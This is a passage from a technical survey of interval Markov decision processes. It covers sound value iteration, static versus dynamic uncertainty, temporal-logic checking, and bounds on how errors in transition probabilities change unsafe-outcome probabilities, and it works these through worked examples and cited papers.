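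How often zero lower bounds occur in learned models is open to dispute. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval MDP stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. They argue that models from reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. That holds for observed frequencies, but a safety guarantee also has to allow for transitions missing from the records, and without further assumptions the intervals for those transitions start at 0. The analyst can restore a fixed support by assuming that the list of possible next states is complete. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that a known minimum for all positive transition probabilities is also enough, but in either case the guarantee depends on the assumption being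 true.

### What sound stopping costs

Meggendorfer and colleagues compared a prototype of the sound method with PRISM, a widely used model checker that stops when the values hardly change, on four interval models with 20,736 to 217,155 states. The prototype was faster on two models and took about twice as long on the other two, even though the sound method has to update two values per state and continue until they meet. The prototype took 52 to 88 seconds to reach a guaranteed precision of one in a million, while PRISM took 25 to 111 seconds to stop. The two programs differ in more than their stopping rule, so these times do not show how much time the sound rule adds, but they suggest that speed is a weak reason not to use the sound method.

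The gap was much larger between methods that solve nature's problem directly and methods that first build the whole game between the operator and nature. On a 15 by 15 grid, the prototype took 2 seconds, while a program by Chatterjee and colleagues that builds the game had not finished after 15 minutes. On a 100 by 100 grid, the prototype took 12 seconds. These tests concerned long-run average rewards rather than unsafe probabilities, and part of the difference may come from the programming languages, since the prototype was written in Java and the other program in Python. Still, building the game requires listing the corners of every set, which takes exponential time in any language. With L1 and L2 balls, for which the researchers found no competing tool, the prototype solved models with over a million states in under a minute.

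### Properties that depend on the history

Some safety requirements concern the order or number of events rather than a single state. Suppose a job also counts as unsafe if the machine faults twice. The state Fault does not record whether a fault is the first or the second. An automaton, a finite-state device that reads the run, can keep track of this. Here it needs three states: no fault yet, one fault, and violation.

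The product construction pairs every state of the model with every state of the automaton. Work then has two relevant copies, one before the first fault and one after it. The transition intervals stay the same, and a violation is again a run that reaches an unsafe state. When the machine runs cautiously, the probability that it faults before finishing is 0.012/0.062, or 0.194. After a first fault, the worst-case probability of a crash or a second fault is 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.194, or 0.25. The worst-case probability of a violation is therefore 0.194 × 0.25, or about 0.048. When the machine runs fast, it is about 0.088. A policy for the product may choose different actions before and after the first fault, so it has as much memory as the automaton. Nature has the same memory but doesn't use it in this example, because the same distribution is worst in both copies.

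Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes properties of whole runs, such as "the drone reaches its target again and again and never gets stuck". Reaching a particular state may not be enough to satisfy such a property, because it can depend on what happens infinitely often. Bahmani and colleagues show that, if the interval MDP is stable, the problem can be solved in two steps. A graph search finds the end components of the product in which a run can satisfy the property forever. Robust value iteration then computes the highest worst-case probability of reaching one of them.

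The split fails when intervals include zero. In one of their examples, the agent can satisfy the property with probability 2/3 by always choosing the same action, but it can reach a state where success is certain with a probability of only 1/3. Nature can keep the run from reaching that state by repeatedly sending it back to where it was, but doing so forever satisfies the property. Intervals that include zero therefore turn the problem into a full game, and they also restrict the choice of automaton. Many compact automata are nondeterministic, meaning they sometimes have several possible next states. In a stable interval MDP, any automaton that works for ordinary MDPs is suitable. In an unstable one, it must be possible to choose each next state from the past alone, whatever nature does later. Deterministic automata always meet this condition but can be exponentially larger.

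Bahmani and colleagues tested two algorithms on models of a drone with 787 to 2,430 states and up to 14.9 million transitions, and on models of a spacecraft with up to 7,200 states. The first algorithm is a version of value iteration that multiplies the upper value by a factor α slightly below 1 in every round and stops when the upper value no longer exceeds the lower one. The factor forces the two values to meet, but it also pushes the upper value below the true value, so the result is not guaranteed to be precise when they meet.

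The algorithm returns the lower value, which never overstates the probability of success and therefore gives a valid safety bound, though the bound can be loose. If the machine always runs cautiously and α is 0.999, the algorithm stops with a success probability of about 0.966 instead of 0.9835. This error of less than 2% in the chance of success about doubles the bound on the chance of a crash, from 0.0165 to 0.034. Moving α closer to 1 reduces the error, but the engineer cannot determine from the stopping rule how close α needs to be.

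The second algorithm, strategy improvement, avoids this problem. It fixes nature's probabilities, finds the best policy for the resulting MDP with a linear program, recomputes nature's probabilities by sorting, and repeats until nothing changes. With exact arithmetic, it finds the exact value. On a model with 1,600 states, it converged after about five iterations. It is unclear which algorithm is faster, because strategy improvement is sometimes slower according to the main text but faster on all benchmarks according to the appendix.

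Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses requirements such as "from every state that the machine can reach, the probability of a crash is at most 0.1", and can nest them. Puggelli and colleagues showed in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (2013) that checking such formulas takes polynomial time for convex sets that are rectangular by state and action. The check covers all policies as well as all models. Checking a limit on the unsafe probability therefore means maximizing that probability over both, which is easier than finding a policy that keeps it low under the worst-case model. For the machine, always running fast gives the highest unsafe probability, 0.0256, so the machine meets a limit of 0.03 under any policy.

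### Policy iteration

Robust policy iteration computes the worst-case values of the current policy, switches to any action that improves on those values, and repeats until no switch helps. Starting with fast, the engineer finds worst-case values of 0.0256 for Work and 0.0938 for Fault. Taking one cautious step and using these values afterward gives 0.0251, which is lower than 0.0256, so the policy changes to cautious. The cautious policy has a worst-case value of 0.0165. One fast step would now give 0.0173, which is higher, so the algorithm stops.

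Suilen and colleagues report that researchers seem to prefer this method for uncertain MDPs because it solves fewer inner problems, but they know of no large experiment that confirms the advantage. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) combines a version of the method with a fast inner algorithm for L1 sets. In the paper's tests, this combination was many orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration with a general linear programming solver. Much of that gain may come from the inner algorithm, which value iteration could use too.

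Suilen and Pérez's linear program, mentioned in the previous section, evaluates a policy against nature exactly in polynomial time. Bahmani and colleagues' objection that evaluating each policy needs a linear program of exponential size therefore does not hold in general, although it does hold for a program that lists all corners.

### Several agents acting at once

The same ideas extend to systems in which several agents act simultaneously, such as aircraft that share an airspace. In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) model these systems as games with transition intervals. If two players have opposite goals, nature sides with the opponent. In each state, the algorithm solves nature's problem for every combination of actions and then solves a small matrix game, in which the players may need to randomise. He and Parker report that this takes about as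 long as solving the same games with known probabilities. If the players' goals are different but not opposite, the analysis looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone. The equilibrium has to hold in every model in the set, and there may not be one that does, even if each model has its own.

### Tools

The model checkers PRISM and Storm both handle basic questions about interval MDPs. According to Suilen and colleagues, PRISM makes such models easier to write, while Storm is stronger on parametric MDPs. IntervalMDP.jl, a Julia package, focuses on parallel computation and covers reachability and discounted rewards. At the end of 2024, Meggendorfer and colleagues found that neither PRISM nor IntervalMDP.jl had a sound stopping rule for interval MDPs, and that PRISM required lower bounds above zero. They compared their prototype with PRISM on four models, and IntervalMDP.jl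 ran out of memory while loading each one, probably because it stores every transition explicitly. Since then, He and Parker have added interval games to PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM.

An engineer whose tool lacks a sound stopping rule can still obtain a guarantee by raising the tool's final values slightly and then applying one more round of robust value iteration. If no value rises in that round, the raised values are valid upper bounds for every model in the set, however they were computed. Otherwise, the engineer has to run the tool longer or raise the values further and check again.

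## Whether the unknown probabilities are fixed or may change at every step

Robust value iteration allows the transition probabilities to change in every round, even for a state that the run has visited before. A real machine may instead have an unknown crash probability that stays the same from one fault to the next. The bounds in the previous section hold in both cases. For other requirements, such as a limit on crashes within a given number of steps, the worst case depends on whether the probabilities can change during a run.

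### One choice for the whole run or a new choice at every step

Under static uncertainty, nature picks one transition function from the uncertainty set before the run starts and keeps it throughout. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature picks again at every step and can base the choice on everything that has happened so far. Suilen and colleagues credit Iyengar with these two terms and note that Nilim and El Ghaoui independently distinguished "time-stationary" from "time-varying" models.

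Researchers in verification use other names for these two cases. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006), in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties*, call a Markov chain with transition intervals an uncertain Markov chain if the probabilities are fixed and an interval Markov decision process (MDP) if they may change at every step. The second name is confusing, because many authors call any MDP with intervals an interval MDP. Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017), in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*, use the clearer terms "once-and-for-all" and "at-every-step".

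Accounts differ on which version came first. Sen and colleagues say that Jonsson and Larsen's interval Markov chains were static, while Bart and colleagues say they were dynamic. Both descriptions have some basis in the definition that Bart and colleagues attribute to Jonsson and Larsen. An implementation is a single Markov chain, which sounds static, but the chain may contain several copies of a state, each with different probabilities, so the probabilities can change between visits.

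Static uncertainty fits a machine whose properties are fixed but unknown, such as the one with the missing nameplate, while dynamic uncertainty fits a machine that wears, heats up or meets changing conditions during a run. In an example from Sen and colleagues, a system sends messages over an unreliable medium. The probability of losing a message may depend only on which medium was chosen, or it may vary over time with events that nobody fully understands. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) describes a wireless sensor network in which the loss probability is uncertain because of radio conditions, moving sensors and bursts of traffic, all of which can change between messages.

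Merging states also calls for dynamic uncertainty, even if the probabilities in the original system stay constant. In the earlier example, the crash probability of the merged Fault state can change from one fault to the next if either the technician or the trainee may respond each time, but not if the same person is on duty for the whole job.

Whether to treat the probabilities as fixed depends on whether they change during a run. A machine that wears noticeably over months but hardly at all during one job has nearly fixed probabilities within each job. A static bound therefore holds for every job, as long as the uncertainty set contains the probabilities at the time of that job.

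### Why the two agree when there is no step limit

For the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state in an interval Markov chain, static and dynamic uncertainty give the same worst case. Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013), in *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains*, prove this in two steps:

1. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature may choose the same distribution at every visit to a state. Every static choice is therefore also a possible dynamic one, and the dynamic worst case is at least as high as the static one.
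2. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature has a best response that depends only on the current state. This response uses one distribution per state, so it is also a static choice, and the static worst case is at least as high as the dynamic one.

The second step holds because, without a step limit, the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each possible next state is the same every time a run returns to a given state. The same distribution is therefore worst on every visit. Rectangularity is also needed so that the worst distributions for the different states together form one model in the set.

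Bart and colleagues prove a version for implementations that may split states into copies or merge states with the same label. For each implementation, they construct two chains with the original structure and fixed probabilities, one at least as likely to reach the target as the implementation and one at most as likely. Iyengar proved the corresponding result for rewards in MDPs whose sets are rectangular by state and action. Suilen and colleagues state his result for agents and natures without memory, so their version does not by itself show that memory gives nature no advantage. For that claim they cite separate work, which covers discounted rewards and closed convex sets that are rectangular by state.

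The engineer therefore doesn't need to find out whether the machine's crash probability varies between 0.03 and 0.07 or has one fixed value in that range. In both cases, the worst-case unsafe probability is 0.0256 for fast and 0.0165 for cautious.

Under static uncertainty, an operator can't lower the worst case for the machine by learning the fixed probabilities during the job and adapting to them. One model in the set has the highest fault and crash probabilities and the lowest probability of finishing, and even an operator who knew these values exactly could not bring the unsafe probability below 0.0165. Learning may still help in other models, and it can lower the worst case when the set is not rectangular. The worst cases for fixed and changing probabilities can also differ when the operator cannot observe the current state.

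### A limit of three steps

Suppose a system in state s stays there with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to m or n. Nature decides how to divide the remaining 0.5 between them. From m, the system enters the unsafe state one step later with probability 0.6. From n, it does so two steps later with probability 0.9. In both cases, it otherwise ends safely. The requirement covers the first three steps.

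Let x be the probability of moving from s to m, so that 0.5 − x is the probability of moving to n. Under static uncertainty, x is the same at every visit to s. The system can become unsafe within three steps in the following ways:

| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| to m, then unsafe | 0.6x |
| to n, then unsafe two steps later | 0.9(0.5 − x) |
| stay in s, to m, then unsafe | 0.5 × 0.6x |

The sum is 0.6x + 0.45 − 0.9x + 0.3x, which equals 0.45 for every x. No fixed division is any worse than another.

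Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can raise the unsafe probability by changing x between steps. With three steps left, the system has time to take the slower, more dangerous route through n, so nature sends the whole 0.5 there, which contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the system is still in s after the first step, the two remaining steps are too few for the route through n. Nature then sends the whole 0.5 to m, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. The unsafe probability is 0.60, a third higher than under any fixed division.

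The gap depends on the number of steps:

| Steps allowed | Static worst case | Dynamic worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.788 | 0.825 |
| 10 | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| no limit | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With two steps, nature has only one choice that matters. From three steps on, the gap halves with each additional step, because nature gains only from switching to m near the end, and the more steps there are, the less likely the system is to still be in s by then. Without a step limit, there are no final steps in which switching would help, so nature does best by always moving to n.

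The distinction matters only in models that have cycles, because otherwise nature never chooses twice for the same state. Suilen and colleagues say that the horizon must also be infinite, but the worst cases differ in this example, which has a horizon of three steps.

Static and dynamic uncertainty can give the same result even with a step limit. For example, when the machine runs fast, Fault is at least as dangerous as Work, and Work at least as dangerous as Done, however many steps are left, so the same distribution is worst at every step. An engineer can check for this during robust value iteration. If one choice of distributions is worst in every round, a single model attains the computed value, so the dynamic bound is also the static worst case.

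### Copies of a state

The three-step example becomes an ordinary reachability problem if each state also includes the number of steps remaining. State s then has three copies, with three, two and one steps left. Robust value iteration treats these copies as separate states, so nature may choose a different x for each, and the result is 0.60.

Static uncertainty requires x to be the same in all copies. This constraint links the choices at different states, so the uncertainty set of the larger model is not rectangular, even though the original set was. Dropping the constraint expands the larger model's set into a rectangular one, whose worst case is the dynamic worst case. Chen and colleagues' proof still applies to the larger model, but the fixed model it yields may use different probabilities for different copies of s, so it may not match any single model in the original set.

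An automaton that tracks the history of a run has the same effect. Suppose a relay ends each cycle in position A or B, the probability of A is between 0.1 and 0.9, and an accident happens if the relay is in A after the first cycle and in B after the second. If the probability of A is fixed at x, the accident has probability x(1 − x), which is at most 0.25. If the probability of A can change between cycles, it can be 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so the probability of an accident can be as high as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

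Dutreix and Coogan (2018), in *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains*, point out that in their product of model and automaton, copies of the same transition may have different probabilities, depending on the path so far. They therefore state their bounds for dynamic uncertainty. The properties they consider include everything that LTL can express.

For LTL under static uncertainty, Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell developed a method that repeatedly adjusts the transition probabilities to make the property more likely. According to Bart and colleagues, the method converges, but not necessarily to the global optimum. This is a serious limitation for safety because the search for the most dangerous fixed model may end at a local maximum. The true worst case may then be higher, so the result is not a valid upper bound.

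### Requirements that combine several probabilities

A PCTL formula can combine limits on several probabilities. One such formula requires that the next step from state s in the three-step example leads to m with probability at most 0.25 or to n with probability at most 0.25. Every fixed x satisfies this requirement, because the two probabilities add up to 0.5 and so cannot both exceed 0.25.

Sen and colleagues' definition for dynamic uncertainty gives the opposite answer because it evaluates each limit separately against all of nature's choices. Nature can break the first limit by sending all of the 0.5 to m and the second by sending it all to n, so neither limit holds and the formula is false. Sen and colleagues say the two kinds of uncertainty can give different answers once a formula contains at least two probabilistic operators, even if neither is inside the other.

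The dynamic answer is more cautious in this example, but not always. The formula "it is not true that the next step leads to m with probability at most 0.25" is true under the dynamic definition, because nature can raise the probability to 0.5, but false under the static definition, because some fixed models never move to m. If a formula only joins simple probability limits with "and" and "or", and it holds under the dynamic definition, it also holds under the static one. If the limits are negated or nested, the analyst has to check whether the dynamic result carries over.

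### How hard the calculations are

Static uncertainty is harder to analyse because several parts of a formula may refer to the same unknown probabilities. The equation for V multiplies an unknown transition probability by an unknown value. Nature's local choice removes the transition probability from the equation under dynamic uncertainty, but under static uncertainty it has to remain as a shared variable. Sen and colleagues therefore reduce the static problem to a system of polynomial inequalities.

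| Question about interval Markov chains | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Highest or lowest probability of ever reaching a state | P-complete | P-complete |
| PCTL formulas | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in PSPACE | P-complete |

P-complete problems are among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. For dynamic uncertainty, Sen and colleagues had shown only that checking PCTL formulas is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly not in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues report that later work improved this bound to coNP, which means that every violation has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues then gave a polynomial-time algorithm.

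Their algorithm starts from a linear program with one constraint for every corner of nature's sets. There may be exponentially many corners, but the ellipsoid method can solve the program without listing them. It tests candidate values for all states, and each test only requires finding a violated constraint or showing that there is none. Solving nature's problem at each state does this. Because the two kinds of uncertainty give the same result for reachability, the algorithm also covers the static case.

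Chen and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm for PCTL under static uncertainty would also solve the Square-Root-Sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers stays below a given limit. Two such sums can be so close that telling them apart may take a very large number of digits. Researchers have been trying since 1976 to establish whether the problem is in NP. Chen and colleagues conclude that a substantially better upper bound than PSPACE would require a breakthrough on that question.

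Hashemi and colleagues describe dynamic uncertainty as a relaxation of static uncertainty, which they say is often intractable. They use the dynamic version to merge states with equivalent behaviour. In their network of N sensors, only the number of failed sensors matters, so a model with 2ᴺ states shrinks to N + 1 states. The loss probability in that network has a single source, but the interval model drops this link between the sensors. Keeping that link would require a model with shared parameters.

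### Probabilities that are positive but have no lower bound

Static and dynamic uncertainty can also differ without a step limit if the intervals exclude their endpoints. *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (Sproston, 2018) gives an example that applies to repairs. Suppose each attempt to repair a part succeeds with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the operator tries again after each failure.

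If the chance of success per attempt is fixed, the repair eventually succeeds with probability 1, however small that chance is. If the chance can change, it may be 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, in which case the probability that the repair never succeeds is 0.29. If it starts at 1/2048 and halves in the same way, the probability that the repair ever succeeds is below 0.001. This could happen if each failed attempt damages the part further.

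Chen and colleagues' proof does not apply here because nature has no best response, since for every positive repair probability there is a smaller one that is worse. With any fixed positive probability, the repair eventually succeeds with probability 1, but if nature can change the probability at every step, it can lower it fast enough that the repair may never succeed. If the interval includes 0, nature can prevent the repair by choosing 0, whether or not the probability is fixed. If the interval has a positive lower bound, the repair eventually succeeds with probability 1 in both cases.

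This matters for learned models because analysts sometimes assume that a transition is possible without saying how likely it is, which creates this kind of interval. That assumption is enough to show that a fixed machine will eventually finish its job. To show the same for a deteriorating machine, the analyst has to justify a positive lower bound on that probability.

Sproston gives polynomial-time algorithms that decide, for both fixed and changing transition probabilities, whether all or some of nature's choices make the probability of reaching a state exactly 0 or exactly 1. Most of them resemble the methods for ordinary MDPs. If nature can change the transition probabilities at every step, deciding whether it can keep the probability of reaching the state below 1 requires a special algorithm based on end components, because nature's choices may have to depend on how many it has already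 made.

### Which bound is safe to use

A dynamic upper bound on the unsafe probability is also valid for a static system with the same uncertainty set, because the dynamic model allows the probabilities to stay the same at every step, but the bound may be too high. If x is fixed in the three-step example, the true probability is 0.45, and an engineer who reports the dynamic bound of 0.60 could reject a system that meets a limit of 0.5.

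A static bound may be too low for a system that changes during a run. If the same engineer assumes a fixed x and reports 0.45, but x can change after the first step, the true probability may be as high as 0.60.

If the set is not rectangular, a static bound can fail even without a step limit. Suppose a machine behaves like the new build when warm, with frequent but less dangerous faults, and like the old build when cold, with rarer but more dangerous ones. If the temperature stays the same for the whole job, the earlier bound of 0.0089 for the fast policy holds. But if the machine is warm while it works and cools as soon as a fault stops it, it faults as often as the new build and crashes as easily as the old one. Its unsafe probability is then 0.0206, the worst case over the intervals that contain both builds.

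An engineer who knows how the temperature changes can include it in the state. Work and Fault then each have a warm and a cold copy, with their own probabilities. This gives a tighter bound than letting nature choose freely, but it requires more states and more probabilities to estimate. The same approach works for wear or for the person on duty.

Under dynamic uncertainty, the probabilities can change but must stay within the uncertainty set. The machine's guarantee of 0.0165 under the cautious policy assumes that the crash probability after a fault never exceeds 0.07. If wear raises it to 0.10, the unsafe probability is 0.0234, and the guarantee fails under both kinds of uncertainty. For a drifting system, the set must contain every value the probabilities will take while the guarantee is in force. Records of past behaviour cannot show that it does without an assumption about how fast or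 how far the system can drift.

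## How errors in transition probabilities change the probability of an unsafe outcome

Engineers often have a single estimated model and a rough idea of its accuracy instead of an uncertainty set. They need to know how far the computed unsafe probability can be from the true one. Here P is the model the engineer uses, P′ is the true model, and V and V′ are the unsafe probabilities under P and P′ for the same policy. For the machine running fast, P has the original values and P′ has the worst values the intervals allow, so V(Work) is 0.0099 and V′(Work) is 0.0256.

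### Errors that add up from step to step

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences, which equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. In state Work, changing P to P′ moves 0.01 from Done to Fault and 0.01 from Done to Work, so the distance is 0.02. The distance in state Fault is also 0.02.

Suppose the distance is at most ε in every state, and let Vₙ and V′ₙ be the probabilities of reaching an unsafe state within n steps. Subtracting one value equation from the other gives

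V′ₙ(s) − Vₙ(s) = Σ P′(s, s′) [V′ₙ₋₁(s′) − Vₙ₋₁(s′)] + Σ [P′(s, s′) − P(s, s′)] Vₙ₋₁(s′).

The first sum is an average of the errors for n − 1 steps, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The second sum is at most ε, because at most ε of probability moves between states, and the probability of an unsafe outcome differs by at most 1 between any two states. Each further step therefore adds at most ε to the error, so the error in the probability of an unsafe outcome within H steps is at most Hε.

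This is the safety version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to Kearns and Singh, who introduced it in 2002 to study exploration. Their version limited the error in each transition probability, and in 2003 Kakade and colleagues limited the error in the whole distribution instead. When rewards are known exactly and lie between 0 and 1 per step, the lemma bounds the error in a policy's discounted value by γε/(1 − γ)². *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, so the bound grows with the square of the horizon. Over H steps without discounting, the bound is εH(H − 1)/2. The bound is quadratic because one wrong step can lose the rewards of all the remaining steps. A run can crash only once, so the bound on the error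 in the probability of an unsafe outcome grows only in proportion to H.

Even so, it soon becomes useless. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, Hε is 1, and any two probabilities differ by at most 1. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to double counting: the sum keeps adding errors for runs that have already gone wrong. They look instead at the overlap of the two models' distributions over states, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap starts at 1, and at least a fraction 1 − ε of it survives each step. If the unsafe states are final, the error in the unsafe probability after H steps is therefore at most

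1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ.

For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this bound is 0.634. No better bound is possible from ε and H alone. If a model contains no crashes and the real machine crashes with probability 0.01 in every step, the error after 100 steps equals the bound. Zacchia Lun and colleagues cite the same formula from Bian and Abate (2017), who proved it for every property of the first H steps, not only for reaching a state.

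For the machine, with ε = 0.02, both bounds are more than twenty times too high:

| Steps allowed | Actual error | Hε | 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.06 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.0075 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.0153 | 1 | 0.64 |

The bound doubles if the engineer also uses the model to choose the policy. Suppose the computed unsafe probability of every policy is wrong by at most e, and the engineer chooses the policy with the lowest computed value. That value may be too low by e, and the value for the safest policy may be too high by e, so the chosen policy's true unsafe probability can be up to 2e higher than the safest policy's. Lobel and Parr give the same argument for rewards.

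### Errors weighted by visits

Without a step limit, the same subtraction gives an exact formula. Treat P and P′ as matrices and V and V′ as vectors, and set the rows of the final states to zero, because a run stops there. Then

V′ − V = P′(V′ − V) + (P′ − P)V,

and solving for the difference gives

V′ − V = (I − P′)⁻¹(P′ − P)V.

The inverse equals I + P′ + P′² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ in a run that starts in s. It exists if runs in the true model eventually reach a final state with probability 1 from every state. The other factor, (P′ − P)V, gives each state's local error, which is the change in the average danger of its next states. The total error is each state's expected visits times its local error, summed over all states.

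| State | Expected visits | Local error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 12.2 | 0.00069 | 0.0084 |
| Fault | 0.37 | 0.0198 | 0.0072 |

The contributions add up to 0.0157 before rounding, the full rise from 0.0099 to 0.0256. Both distributions have the same total variation error, but the local error in Fault is almost 30 times as large. In Fault, 0.02 of probability moves from Work, with a danger of 0.0099, to Crash, with a danger of 1. In Work, the probability moves from Done to Fault and Work, which are only slightly more dangerous. Work still contributes more because a run visits it about 33 times as often. Errors in a state's transition probabilities would have no effect if all its next states were equally dangerous.

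The total is exact, but the split between states is partly a matter of convention. The formula also holds with P and P′ exchanged, using the visits in the engineer's model and the dangers in the true one. It then assigns 0.0118 to Work and 0.0039 to Fault. The split changes because extra faults add more risk when each fault is more dangerous, and this joint effect can't be attributed to either state alone.

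Because no local error can exceed ε, the identity also gives a bound of ε times the expected number of steps in a run, which requires no step limit. For the machine, this bound is 0.02 × 12.5 = 0.25. It is still far too high, but it stays the same however long the engineer lets the machine run.

The visits are those of the policy being evaluated, which may differ from the policy that produced the data. So a model that is accurate on average over its training data can still be badly wrong about another policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the simulation lemma for this case, with one term for the average error on the data and another for the difference between the two policies.

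### Transitions missing from the model

Suppose an engineer's model says that a machine in standby stays there forever, so the computed probability of a crash is 0. If the real machine crashes from standby with probability one in a million per step, it eventually crashes with probability 1. Lowering that probability to one in a billion only delays the crash. In general, if the model omits a crash transition of probability ε, the error per step is ε and the machine spends an expected 1/ε steps in standby, so the error in the crash probability is ε × 1/ε = 1 for every positive ε.

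In *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games*, Solan (2000) uses a two-state example of this kind to show that a long-run value can jump when a transition probability changes by an arbitrarily small amount. With a step limit, the value does not jump. For example, the machine in standby crashes within 1,000 steps with probability of only about 0.001.

Solan also proved that the jump cannot happen if the models keep the same support. In that case, the long-run values approach the limit model's value as the transition probabilities approach those of the limit model. He proved this for two-player stochastic games, which include Markov chains and MDPs.

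In *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, Chatterjee (2011) argues that equal support is often a realistic assumption, because designers usually know which variables a step can change and have to estimate only the probabilities. This is plausible for a communication protocol but less so for a physical machine, which may fail in a way nobody listed. Methods that learn from runs rely either on knowing which transitions are possible or on the minimum positive probability mentioned earlier, and *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) credits Daca and colleagues (2017) with observing that statistical guarantees require some information of this kind.

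A missing transition can cause a jump only if the model has a set of non-final states that a run can never leave. No jump occurs, for example, when the engineer's records contain no crash after a fault. The computed value of 0 is wrong, but the true value approaches 0 as c does, because the job finishes with probability 0.10 in each step, which leaves little time for rare events. An engineer can find such sets of states with a graph search and check their possible exits first.

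### Bounds on ratios

When two models have the same support, relative errors lead to a bound that does not depend on the length of a run. Chatterjee derives it from a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell, which expresses the probability of ending in a given final state as one sum of products divided by another. Each product contains one transition probability from every non-final state. The machine has two non-final states, and the formula is

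V(Work) = fc / [fc + dc + d(1 − c)],

which simplifies to the familiar fc/(d + fc). Suppose no transition probability changes by more than a factor r. Each product then changes by at most r², and so do the two sums. If the numerator rises by that factor and the denominator falls by it, the unsafe probability rises by r⁴. With n non-final states, the limit is r²ⁿ.

The largest ratio of a worst value to its original value for fast is 0.03/0.02, or 1.5. The unsafe probability can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1.5⁴, about 5.06, which limits it to 0.050. It actually rises by a factor of 2.58. For this machine, the ratio bound is much more useful than the bound of 0.25 from the length of the run.

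Chatterjee's theorem itself is more general and less precise. It limits the difference between the two probabilities to

r²ᴺ − 1,

where N is the number of all states, including final ones. It covers every parity condition, a type of requirement on the states that a run visits infinitely often, and it also applies to games with two players. For the machine it gives 1.5⁸ − 1, or 24.6, which is useless as a limit on a difference between probabilities. Leaving out the final states and keeping the result as a ratio makes the difference between a useless bound and a useful one.

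To apply the theorem to absolute errors, Chatterjee divides the largest error by the smallest positive transition probability in one of the models. The divisor should be the smallest positive probability across both models. If a probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, dividing the error by 0.5 gives a relative change of 50%, but the larger value is twice the smaller. This correction matters little when errors are small. With either divisor, the result depends heavily on the rarest transition, because an error of 0.001 is negligible for a probability of 0.88 but can double a probability of 0.001.

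The bound's other weakness is that its exponent grows with the number of states. If all probabilities are accurate to within 1%, the ratio bound is 1.04 for two non-final states, 7.3 for a hundred and over 400 million for a thousand. Some dependence on size is unavoidable, as Chatterjee shows with a Markov chain in which, for small errors, the difference grows in proportion to the number of states.

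He also bounds the loss from choosing a policy in a slightly wrong model. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability. A deterministic memoryless policy that is optimal in one MDP is within ε of the optimum in any other with the same support if no transition probability differs by more than

(η/2) × [(1 + ε/2)^(1/(2N)) − 1].

For the machine, with η = 0.012 and ε = 0.01, every probability would have to be accurate to within 0.0000037. Mistakenly choosing cautious instead of fast is only 0.002 worse at the original values, so the condition requires far more accuracy than this decision needs. For games in which both players move at once, *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) still lists as an open question whether strategies can remain nearly optimal under all sufficiently small errors in the transition probabilities.

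### One error bound for many properties

Whether a single error bound can cover many properties of the same learned model depends on the properties. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes a set of states by what can or must happen from them, without probabilities, so which states satisfy a CTL formula depends only on the support (the transitions with nonzero probability). A typical question about the model is how likely a run is to stay in one such set, A, until it reaches another, B.

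A finite model allows only finitely many of these questions, because each state is in B, in A but not in B, or in neither. A model with four states allows at most 3⁴ = 81. If the learned model has the right support, Chatterjee's bound applies to every question with the same exponent, so sufficiently accurate transition probabilities make all 81 answers accurate at once. This does not extend to PCTL formulas with nested probability limits, because a tiny error can move an inner probability across its limit and change the set A or B.

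No single error bound can cover all LTL formulas. Suppose the relay ends each cycle in position A or B, and the model puts the probability of A at 0.50 when the true probability is 0.51. For any fixed n, LTL can express that more than 50.5% of the first n cycles end in A. For n = 100, the model gives this a probability of 0.46, while the true probability is 0.54. For n = 100,000, the model gives 0.0008, while the true probability is 0.9992.

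More data can bring the estimate closer to 0.51, but as long as any error remains, a sufficiently long formula will have probabilities that differ by almost 1 between the true and estimated models. The ratio bound does not prevent this, because its exponent grows with the number of states in the product of model and automaton. That number increases with n, since the automaton has to count the cycles that ended in A. If the estimated model has the right support, enough data can make the answer to any one LTL formula accurate, but no finite amount is enough for all LTL formulas.

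### Which transition deserves more data

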